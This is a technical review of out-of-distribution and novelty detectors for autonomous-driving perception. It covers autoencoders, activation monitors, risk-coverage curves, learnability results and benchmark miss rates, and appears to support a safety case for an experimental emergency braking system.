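An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, can detect novelty from the camera image alone, without using the perception network. Its novelty score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, and this score should be large for unfamiliar objects. The safety case for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system, uses this kind of detector.

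A low reconstruction error shows only that the autoencoder can copy the image. An unfamiliar scene made of simple shapes, such as an overturned white lorry across the road, might be easier to reconstruct than a familiar but crowded pavement. A small object also has little effect on the average error because it covers few pixels. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulator study in which two other methods outperformed a variational autoencoder, a common variant.

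### Records of neuron activation patterns

An early proposal for driving came from formal-methods researchers, who try to prove properties of software. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each neuron in a late layer to one bit, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For each class, their monitor stores every bit pattern that a correctly classified training image produced. It flags a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than γ bits.

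They tested the idea on handwritten digits and on German traffic signs, where they built the monitor only for the stop sign.

| Test | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
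| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With a larger γ, the monitor raises fewer flags and more of them are correct, but it misses more errors. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of test images. At γ = 2 the monitor flagged 0.60% of images, and 31.66% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 16% of all errors. At γ = 0 it caught about 69%, but nearly nine in ten flags were false alarms. The test images resembled the training data, so these figures do not measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar objects.

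Cheng and colleagues emphasise that when the monitor flags an input, the training data certainly produced no similar pattern. They expect this guarantee to make certification easier than a statistical claim would. But it covers only flagged inputs, whereas G3 concerns the inputs the monitor misses, such as a scooter rider who produces a stored pedestrian pattern.

A later variant records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data and flags any input that produces a value outside these ranges. It would miss the bollard in the example above, because each of the bollard's features is normal on its own. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a separate use of the variant in formal verification. Engineers try to prove that no combination of neuron values within the ranges can lead to an unsafe output. The monitor then checks that the values stay within those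 ranges in operation, which gives it a precise role in a safety case. However, the proof covers only the layers after the recorded one, so it cannot show that the earlier layers represented the scene correctly.

### Risk and coverage on four driving datasets

A detector that rejects doubtful outputs reduces errors but leaves the car with less information. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off as the rejection threshold changes. Coverage is the share of outputs the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pixels are wrong. If the detector rejects 200 pixels, including 100 of the wrong ones, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 15% to 6.25%. Rejecting 200 pixels at random would also give 80% coverage but leave risk at about 15%.

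In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) proposes using risk-coverage curves to link a network's performance to its safety requirements. A safety engineer can set a maximum risk and a minimum coverage, then test whether any threshold meets both.

Henriksson and colleagues applied this to three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. They used PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one with the small MobileNet as its backbone and one with the larger ResNet-101. For each of 19 classes, they computed the mean and covariance of the network's outputs on up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They then scored each new pixel by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of its predicted class. They defined risk as 1 − IoU and set an illustrative requirement of at most 15%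 risk with at least 50% coverage.

Each cell below gives the IoU before rejection, the AUC (how well the distance separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones) and the coverage at 15% risk.

| Evaluation set | Images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 500 | 82.5%, 0.89, 99.2% | 80.1%, 0.88, 98.2% | 81.0%, 0.88, 98.7% |
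| KITTI-360 training part (Karlsruhe) | 49,004 | 74.4%, 0.77, 94.6% | 71.7%, 0.73, 62.2% | 76.1%, 0.80, 98.3% |
| KITTI-360 validation part (Karlsruhe) | 12,276 | 72.8%, 0.76, 86.2% | 70.9%, 0.72, 46.4% | 74.7%, 0.79, 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 41,277 | 59.4%, 0.64, 0.3% | 52.8%, 0.61, 0.01% | 68.8%, 0.69, 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 3,281 | 46.9%, 0.63, 0.1% | 47.6%, 0.61, 0.1% | 57.5%, 0.73, 0.6% |
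| BDD100K (Israel) | 362 | 45.1%, 0.61, 0.2% | 42.0%, 0.54, 0.01% | 57.3%, 0.69, 0.1% |

On Cityscapes, rejecting less than 2% of the pixels reduced the risk from between 17% and 20% to the permitted 15%. The method also worked fairly well on KITTI-360, whose images come from another German city and whose labels follow the Cityscapes scheme. On BDD100K, it could meet the risk limit only by rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. The best network needed a limit of 28.59% to keep half of the pixels in that dataset. On A2D2, the same network narrowly failed at the 15% limit and needed one of 15.24%.

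The AUC fell along with the IoU, so the detector became less informative as the networks made more errors. On several sets, PSPNet's risk increased as the threshold became stricter, because the detector was removing correct pixels. The detector uses only the network's 19 output values for each pixel, so a misclassified pixel whose outputs look like those of a correct one gets a low distance.

Henriksson and colleagues warn that the datasets also differ in camera position and labelling. A2D2 splits some classes more finely, so some of the measured errors may come from the labels. But the test also favoured the detector, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds on each image, spread between that image's smallest and largest distance. They did this to show the method's best performance, and they call it infeasible in operation. A real car would have to use a threshold chosen in advance.

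The whole-image figures also do not show where the rejected pixels are. Rejecting 2% of an image does little harm if those pixels are sky, but a distant pedestrian may occupy less than 2%. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger and that the car should proceed with caution after a rejection.

### When foreign images look more likely than familiar ones

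A generative model learns an estimate p(x) of how probable each image is under the training distribution. A detector can flag images with a low p(x) as unfamiliar, a method researchers had proposed by 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this test can fail completely, although it seems the most direct one.

Nalisnick et al. trained Glow, a generative model that can compute an image's probability density p(x) exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs of everyday objects. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which the model had never seen, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number received a density about 2^3300 times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image.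 Two other kinds of generative model also rated house numbers as more likely, and averaging five Glow models did not correct this. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

This happens because the house-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Suppose a model treats each pixel value as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, matching its training data. If images from another dataset have mean 0 and variance 0.25, their values lie closer to the peak, so their log-density is higher by 0.375 per value on average, or 1,152 over a whole image. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow. They used a second-order approximation of the log-likelihood and assumed equal means and a transformation that stretches space equally everywhere. Under these conditions,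 the effect appears whatever weights the model learns.

Making an image greyer can raise the likelihood a model assigns to it. Fog reduces contrast in much the same way, so a monitor that relies on likelihood could rate a foggy street as more familiar than a clear one.

Later scores recovered much of the lost performance. A likelihood ratio, for example, compares p(x) with the likelihood under a second model trained on altered images, which cancels some of the effect of low-level statistics. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested such scores on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. When the second model was trained on blurred images, the ratio's AUROC was 0.947 at normal brightness but 0.312 when the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright, a drop that a developer testing only at normal brightness would have missed. The paper's own score stayed between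 0.807 and 0.965 over all nine brightness levels.

### Whether detection can be learned at all

These failures may all be faults of particular methods, and a better method could learn to flag every kind of unfamiliar input. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility mathematically. An algorithm is trained on only familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

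"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable if every pair of familiar and unknown distributions is possible. The difficulty is that the two distributions can overlap, so some inputs could come from either. A blurred shape at the roadside might be a pedestrian or an unknown object. Whether the detector should flag it depends on how often unknown objects appear, which cannot be learned from familiar examples.

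Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is impossible to learn, even when the distributions never overlap, under three assumptions: the set of possible detectors has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), some detector in the set accepts infinitely many inputs as familiar, and for every input some detector in the set flags it. They showed that, without overlap, a large enough fully connected network can make detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible frames has millions of digits, so the result gives developers no practical assurance.

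The positive results hold only when unfamiliar inputs are restricted. Given a suitable set of detectors, detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. Under mild conditions, nearest-neighbour detection then approaches the best achievable error. A photograph of a forest shown to a street-scene detector probably fits this case. A scooter rider among pedestrians is much closer to the familiar inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible in such cases. They conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the problem remains even without a fixed threshold.

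*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found more cases where detection is learnable by relaxing the definition of learnability, letting the number of examples depend on the familiar distribution instead of requiring one limit for all distributions. Lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. Several added assumptions do make detection learnable, including a known minimum gap τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector then accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region.

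This nearly proves the first half of G3, but it assumes that the gap exists in the world, and the safety case would need evidence for that. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. If a network maps scooter riders and pedestrians to the same feature vectors, there is no gap between them, however different they look in the image. Without a limit on the extent of the familiar data, developers also cannot say in advance how many images they will need.

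### Training on collected outliers

Developers can relax the assumption that training includes only familiar inputs. In outlier exposure, they collect images that contain none of the known classes and train the network to be unsure about them. The usual training loss covers the familiar images, and an added term covers the outliers:

λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k

K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the term. The term is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. The network therefore learns to give low confidence to the collected outliers, so a softmax threshold can flag them. Nalisnick and colleagues note that training on outliers also reduced the house-number problem in a generative model.

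The loss does not directly constrain the network's behaviour on other unfamiliar objects. If developers collect mattresses, tyres and cardboard boxes, the network can identify them by their lack of legs and an upright outline, but this does not help it distinguish a scooter rider from a pedestrian. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) points out that a classifier trained to recognise outliers would need samples from every out-of-distribution source. In the retraining experiment by Hein and colleagues, for example, what the network learned from noise did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

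*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found in a CIFAR-10 experiment that outlier exposure also moved the features of unseen outliers away from those of familiar images. How far this benefit extends probably depends on how closely the new objects resemble the collected ones. Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not remove the basic mismatch, because the network learns to be unsure about selected inputs rather than to recognise a different distribution.

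Developers who use outlier exposure should test on whole categories that they left out of the outlier collection. If they train on mattresses and test on other mattresses, they learn little about how well the detector handles fallen ladders. Even if it does well on ladders, the test covers only objects that someone thought to include.

### Comparison with vision-language embeddings

Another way to keep the features that a small set of driving labels discards is to take them from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors, called embeddings. A detector can use them as follows:

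1. Developers write a short description of each known class, such as "a photo of a pedestrian", and the model turns each description into a vector.
2. On the road, the model turns the image, or the part inside a box, into a vector.
3. The software computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. It divides the similarities by a small temperature, applies the softmax and flags the image if the largest result is low.

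With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.27, 0.21 and 0.19 give a top score of 0.997. Similarities of 0.21, 0.205 and 0.20 give 0.51, which would fall below a threshold of 0.7. Developers can also add descriptions of objects outside the known classes, such as "a photo of a mattress", and flag images that match those descriptions better than those of the known classes.

The best support for this approach here is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that filtering inputs with pretrained representations fixed the failure they had traced to training on a single domain. They built their benchmark to expose that failure, so the results do not show how often such a filter would miss an obstacle on the road.

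Embeddings also provide evidence on a different question from the one in G3. A vision-language model may match a wheelchair user to "pedestrian" with high confidence because its training data included many wheelchair users. If the car's detector was trained on none, the input is out-of-distribution for the detector, but the monitor doesn't flag it. Developers who use a foundation model as a monitor therefore still have to compare its flags with the detector's errors.

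## Measured miss rates on road data

Goal G3 depends on the monitor's miss rate, which is how often it fails to flag something it should. Researchers have tested dozens of detectors on road images, but most publish summary scores designed for ranking methods, and few publish miss rates. A safety engineer has to know what each score leaves out and, where the data allow, use it to work out how many objects the monitor misses.

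### The usual scores

Most tests on road data use anomaly segmentation. The detector scores how unfamiliar each pixel is, and people have marked by hand which pixels belong to objects outside the training labels.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous pixel higher than a random normal one, so it does not depend on how rare anomalous pixels are. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of road images with about 326 pixels of clear road for every obstacle pixel. On this set, a detector that flags 95% of the obstacle pixels and 1% of the road pixels could have an AUROC of 0.97, although 77% of the pixels it flags would be clear road.

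Average precision (AP, also written AUPRC) does depend on how rare anomalous pixels are. It averages precision (the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous) as lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of anomalous pixels flagged) from 0 to 100%. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 0.3% on the obstacle images and 14% on a second set by Chan and colleagues. An AP of 20% is therefore a fair result on the obstacle images but close to guessing on the second set.

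In anomaly segmentation, FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the anomalous ones. The metric therefore fixes the miss rate at 5% and measures only false alarms. That miss rate is also a share of pixels rather than objects. Suppose a test set has 10 large obstacles of 10,000 pixels each and 20 small ones of 250 pixels each. A detector that finds all the large obstacles and none of the small ones flags 95.2% of the anomalous pixels, yet it misses two-thirds of the objects.

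A method can have a high AP and still have a very poor FPR95. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, list the method LR with an AP of 83.7% and an FPR95 of 100% on the same images. LR would have to flag the whole road to flag 95% of the obstacle pixels. This happens when more than 5% of the obstacle pixels share the lowest possible score, because any threshold low enough to flag them also flags every other pixel.

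Component-level scores count objects instead of pixels. Chan and colleagues compare each real object with the flagged regions that touch it. They divide the area of overlap by the area that the object and those regions cover together, leaving out pixels that belong to other real objects. If this ratio, called sIoU, is no higher than a limit τ, the object counts as missed. A flagged region counts as a false detection if the share of it that lies on real objects is no higher than τ. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

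F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of objects missed. Papers usually report the mean F1 over values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

For example, a fallen ladder covers 1,000 pixels, and the detector flags 600 of them along with 400 pixels of road beside it. The sIoU is 600/1,400, or 0.43, so the ladder counts as found at τ = 0.25 and as missed at τ = 0.5. Both thresholds may be too strict for a car that only has to stop, because a few flagged pixels in the right place could be enough. But the score treats an object on the verge the same as one in the lane, and it doesn't measure whether the detector found the object early enough.

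### Thresholds taken from the test answers

Researchers can set the FPR95 threshold only by using the labelled anomalies in the test set. The component scores usually have the same problem. By default, Chan and colleagues pick the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. In the obstacle images, they also discard flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, a limit based on the smallest labelled obstacles. A car in service has no labels for the objects it is about to meet, so these results describe a detector with the best possible setting.

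Developers can instead set the threshold on familiar data, by deciding what share of normal pixels the detector may flag. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes one detector, PixOOD, whose score corresponds directly to the false-positive rate on its training data. Developers can therefore set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate without any examples of anomalies. But this method doesn't control the miss rate, and the false-positive rate may change on new roads.

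The other option is to set the threshold on one set of anomalies and test on a different set. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) does this in part of a new lidar benchmark. This is a fairer test, although the same people chose both sets of objects.

Neither option produces a miss rate for everything a car might meet. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that, without a representative dataset of unfamiliar inputs, developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare the detector with others on chosen datasets, but they cannot measure what share of all unfamiliar inputs it detects. Every miss rate in this section therefore applies only to the collection of objects used in the test.

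### How the driving benchmarks are built

The main camera benchmarks use the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. An object counts as anomalous if it fits none of these classes.

The Lost and Found dataset, from 2016, has the same camera setup as Cityscapes and shows small objects in the road in clear weather. Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes in it. It also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data, so a network that correctly recognised a child would score lower for not flagging the child as an anomaly. Chan and colleagues removed these images and called the remainder "NoKnown".

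Fishyscapes includes relabelled Lost and Found images and a part called Static, which has objects pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their survey because developers also paste objects into images to produce training outliers. A detector trained this way may learn to recognise the pasting.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two tracks. The anomaly track uses web photographs with animals and unknown vehicles anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track contains stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and similar objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany, and it scores only pixels in the road area. The labels are private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

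| Test set | Images | Scenes | Objects | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, NoKnown | 1,043 | 12 | 1,709 | 7 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 | 100 | 262 | 26 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 | 8 | 388 | 31 |

The Lost and Found images are video frames, so the dataset's 1,709 objects are mostly repeated views of a few things. The number of kinds of object is a better guide to how much evidence a test provides. Suppose a detector found every obstacle in SegmentMeIfYouCan and, generously, that the dataset's 31 kinds of obstacle were a random sample of all the kinds that cars encounter. The result would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than about 9% of kinds, because a detector that missed 9.2% of kinds would still have a 5% chance (0.908 to the power of 31) of finding all 31.

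The obstacle track includes some snow and night scenes, but Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images from their numerical results because the shift was so large. Those images were taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, when a driver would also struggle to see a tree stump.

The 2024 BRAVO challenge scores both how well a network's confidence separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones and how well it separates known objects from unknown ones. For the test, Vu and colleagues combined real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, and Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops, lens flare, replaced backgrounds or inserted objects. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) added a track for networks trained on synthetic images.

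Newer benchmarks also label individual anomalous objects. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) introduced one of these, PANIC, and repeats the warning that pixel-level scores do not evaluate small anomalies properly.

### Missed obstacles in camera images

Chan and colleagues published counts of missed objects, which few later papers have done. The table gives their results on the 388 obstacles at τ = 0.25, the most lenient overlap threshold.

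| Method | Objects missed | Share missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 255 | 66% | 4.6 |
| ODIN | 260 | 67% | 3.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 293 | 76% | 3.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 351 | 90% | 8.5 |
| Ensemble | 335 | 86% | 11.5 |
| Road inpainting | 79 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 136 | 35% | 0.5 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble, which earlier safety proposals had favoured, did worse than the plain softmax score. The two best methods, road inpainting and maximised entropy, were built for the task. Road inpainting fills in patches of road from their surroundings and compares the result with the real image. Maximised entropy, a form of outlier exposure, had the fewest false detections but still missed about one obstacle in three. At τ = 0.5 it missed 177 obstacles, or 46%.

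Pixel-level results have improved greatly since then. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on the obstacle track. Its method takes features from large pretrained networks, estimates how probable each image region's features are under the training data, and then averages the scores over whole segments. Its AP is 95.5%, compared with 15.7% for softmax in 2021, and its FPR95 is 0.04%, compared with 16.6%. In a two-megapixel image with the usual amount of road, a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels would also flag about 130,000 pixels of clear road with softmax and about 300 with SAFe.

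Object-level results are worse than pixel-level results. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, a method called RbA has an AP of 95.1% on the obstacle track but a mean F1 of only 57.4%. LR has the highest mean F1, 78.4%. F1 combines misses with false detections, so it doesn't determine the number of misses. If the two are equal in number, LR misses about 22% of the obstacles, or 84 of 388. If it makes no false detections, it misses up to 36%. These are averages over the overlap limits, so the share of obstacles with no flag near them is probably lower. Still, a method with an AP of 95% can have a miss rate that would be unacceptable for pedestrians.

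The simple scores still lag behind. On the same obstacles, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores below 12% for softmax and Mahalanobis distance, against 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly, which judges whole regions. A better network helps somewhat. Shoeb and colleagues used the entropy of the softmax output with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and obtained an AP of 42.7%. Training the same network on collected outliers raised this to 81.5%.

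Much of RbA's success also comes from training with outliers. Its FPR95 on the obstacle track is 3.33% without them and 0.08% with them. Shoeb and colleagues note that little research examines how the choice of outliers affects the result, although different papers use different ones. A safety case that relies on such a detector should list the outlier objects used to train it, because the benchmark may contain similar ones.

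Good results on one benchmark also carry over poorly to another. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two detectors that need no extra training. They perform about equally on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, but the new one's average precision (AP) is about 50 percentage points higher on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. Adding text prompts for out-of-distribution objects raises its AP there to 75.0%, but the prompts help detect a lost tyre only if they cover something similar.

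Delić and colleagues report results for post-processing with SAFe, which uses a segmentation model to find the road, pavement, plants, terrain and sky, then sets the anomaly score in those regions to the lowest value in the image. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, combining this suppression with averaging over segments raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. If the segmentation model includes an obstacle in the road, the obstacle gets the lowest score and no sensible threshold can recover it. The method also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 60 km/h would travel 128 metres.

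Faster methods exist, and some use more than one frame. In *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, Zhu et al. (2025) put boxes around unfamiliar objects and smooth the predictions over a video clip. They report cutting the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%.

### New objects in new surroundings

A benchmark with the same camera, country and weather as the training data tests almost only semantic shift. On the road, new objects also appear in fog or on unfamiliar surfaces, and the change in surroundings can make a detector miss them.

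Chan and colleagues report results on two datasets of objects lying on the road. Lost and Found resembles Cityscapes, while the obstacle track includes other road surfaces, snow and darkness. A detector that models the density of the network's features had an average precision of 61.7% on Lost and Found and 0.8% on the obstacle track. Mahalanobis distance fell from 55.0% to 20.9%. The density method made nearly 11,000 false detections in the obstacle track's 327 images, because this kind of detector also flags unusual road surfaces. The objects differ between the two datasets too, so the surroundings don't account for all of the drop.

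Delić and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on the ISSU benchmark, using two training sets. They tested UNO, a detector trained partly on collected outliers, on single images of road obstacles. Its FPR95 was 1.2% when trained on ISSU's own street scenes and 90.8% when trained on Cityscapes. The same method had scored 0.2% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles. Switching from ISSU to Cityscapes training raised SAFe's FPR95 only from 1.5% to 1.7%, which is good evidence that features from large pretrained networks help with covariate shift. On ISSU's wider range of anomalies, though, SAFe trained on Cityscapes had an FPR95 of 17% to 20% and an AP of about 30%.

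Detection is even harder with lidar. The test set by Yan and colleagues has 3,759 lidar frames from clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night drives, with unfamiliar objects such as cardboard boxes, ladders, office chairs and shopping trolleys. The best detector, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%, an AP of 4.4% and an FPR95 of 32.7%.

Yan and colleagues then set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous points in separate validation anomalies, and applied it to the test drives. LIDO's flagged points had an IoU of 1.07% with the real anomalies. If the threshold still caught 95% of the anomalous points, LIDO flagged about 88 ordinary points for each anomalous one. The flags also lowered the mean IoU for the known classes from 41.0% to 23.0%. Adding a camera to another of the networks lowered its AUROC for all five anomaly scores they tried.

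Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue for separate detectors for the two kinds of shift. A new object usually affects a small part of the image, so they look for it pixel by pixel. Fog affects the whole image, so they compute one score for the frame. To test both at once, they added artificial fog to Lost and Found. They also define a corner case by the training data instead of by human judgement, so fog stops being a corner case once the developers have trained on it. An older scheme lists traffic jams as anomalies, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that drive themselves under limited conditions operate in them.

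*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses separate test sets for different shifts: new objects, changed conditions, and both together. This is more useful for a safety case than one pooled score because a developer can match each figure to a hazard.

Near novelty, meaning an unfamiliar object that resembles a known class, gets much less testing than far novelty. For example, a person on an electric scooter resembles a pedestrian, while a tree stump in the road resembles nothing in Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that class boundaries can be fuzzy, for instance between cars, vans and rickshaws, and exclude ambiguous regions from the scores. Li and colleagues could barely separate dogs from cats, which suggests that miss rates for near novelty would be far higher than those for tree stumps.

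Familiar objects can also appear in unfamiliar states. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned truck, and of people in winter clothes when the pedestrian detector was trained in summer. The anomaly track's labelling rules count anything that fits a Cityscapes class as normal, so a detector that flagged an overturned truck would presumably be marked wrong, even though the flag would be useful in a car.

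### Tests on object detectors

There is less research on object detectors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write that most novelty detectors are for whole-image classification and very few are for object detection. They name VOS, SIREN and a method based on "SAFE" feature vectors (unrelated to the segmentation method above).

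Tests of such methods typically run a detector on photographs chosen to contain none of its training classes, so every box it draws is wrong and the monitor should flag it. Oksuz and colleagues selected their unfamiliar images of wildlife and house numbers this way.

This design has two weaknesses. If an "unfamiliar" photograph also contains a known object, such as a person in the background, the detector may label that object correctly, and the test will penalize the monitor for not flagging it. The children in Lost and Found caused the same problem in segmentation. A test that scores only boxes also leaves out every unfamiliar object that the detector fails to box, such as a mattress.

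*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025) is a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, supervised by an engineer at Volvo Cars. Chen and Wang trained the small version of the YOLOv5 detector on street scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Their monitor measures the Euclidean distance between an image's hidden-layer features and those of the training images. They tested it on scenes from other simulated towns, images with added noise and unrelated pictures of animals.

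Larger distances correlated with worse detection overall, and the animal pictures stood out clearly. The correlation is more valuable because it links the score to errors. The animal pictures are a very easy test, since no car camera will produce a frame without a street in it. Chen and Wang did not test on real roads, and they list the choice of threshold as a limitation.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs are the right target

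All these benchmarks except part of BRAVO score a detector on finding unfamiliar things, whether or not perception got them wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead be judged by whether they reject wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection, because a monitor's purpose is to stop those predictions from causing harm. Networks make mistakes on familiar inputs and often give correct answers on unfamiliar ones, so a monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still miss many errors. From experiments on popular datasets, they conclude that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety.

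*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, adopts the same target. It points out that even the training set usually contains images the network gets wrong. These are in-distribution by definition, so a perfect novelty detector would pass all of them. This target also avoids having to decide what counts as out-of-distribution, which may be unclear for a rickshaw or an unusual van.

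The winning network in BRAVO was DINOv2 with a linear output layer. When Vu and colleagues set its confidence threshold to accept 95% of the correct pixels, it also accepted 38.8% of the wrong ones. This figure, the FPR95, is a true miss rate in this test because the positives are correct pixels and the false positives are errors that pass unflagged. The network missed more than a third of its errors even though it was well calibrated, with a calibration error of only 2.0%.

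A version of DINOv2 with a more elaborate output stage, Mask2Former, was much better than the winner at finding unknown objects, with an FPR95 of 4.5% compared with 12.9%. But it accepted 63.6% of the pixels it misclassified, so a developer who chose between the two networks by their scores on unknown objects would pick the one that misses more of its own errors. Across all the submissions, the combined scores for finding unknown objects and for detecting errors were practically uncorrelated (−0.05).

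The logic of the safety case provides a good reply to Guérin and colleagues. Suppose a car drives in snow, where its developers never trained or tested the detector, and the detector happens to find every pedestrian. A monitor that targets errors should stay silent. But the test results that support goal G2 don't cover snow, so the developers have no grounds for expecting the detector to find the next pedestrian. They also have no grounds for trusting the error monitor, because its miss rate comes from the same tests. A flag for unfamiliar input signals that the car has left the conditions the evidence covers, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

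Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, now treat the approaches as complementary. One monitor checks whether the car is inside its ODD, another checks for inputs that are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and a third checks for signs that the model is failing. They demonstrate this on runway detection for landing aircraft, not on roads. In a driving safety case, the second monitor could support a claim about where the test evidence applies, but only the third supports a claim about the rate of silent failures. Each needs its own measurements.

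Some scope checks have a measurable miss rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* gives the example of a component designed for use in Germany. If driving abroad makes up half of all out-of-scope use, and a position check detects it 99% of the time, the check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use. The 50% and 99% figures come from ordinary data and expert judgement and don't require a sample of unforeseen objects. Detecting the other half still depends on a novelty detector with no absolute figure for its miss rate.

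### Miss rates side by side

The miss rates below are not directly comparable because some count objects, some count pixels or lidar points, and one counts boxes. If a threshold is chosen to produce a set miss rate, the table also gives the share of normal pixels or points that the detector flags at that threshold.

| Task | Shift | Method | Threshold rule | Miss rate | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
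| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | Softmax probability | Best pixel F1 on test labels | 66% of objects | 2021, Chan and colleagues |
| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | Monte Carlo dropout | Best pixel F1 on test labels | 90% of objects | 2021, Chan and colleagues |
| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | Ensemble | Best pixel F1 on test labels | 86% of objects | 2021, Chan and colleagues |
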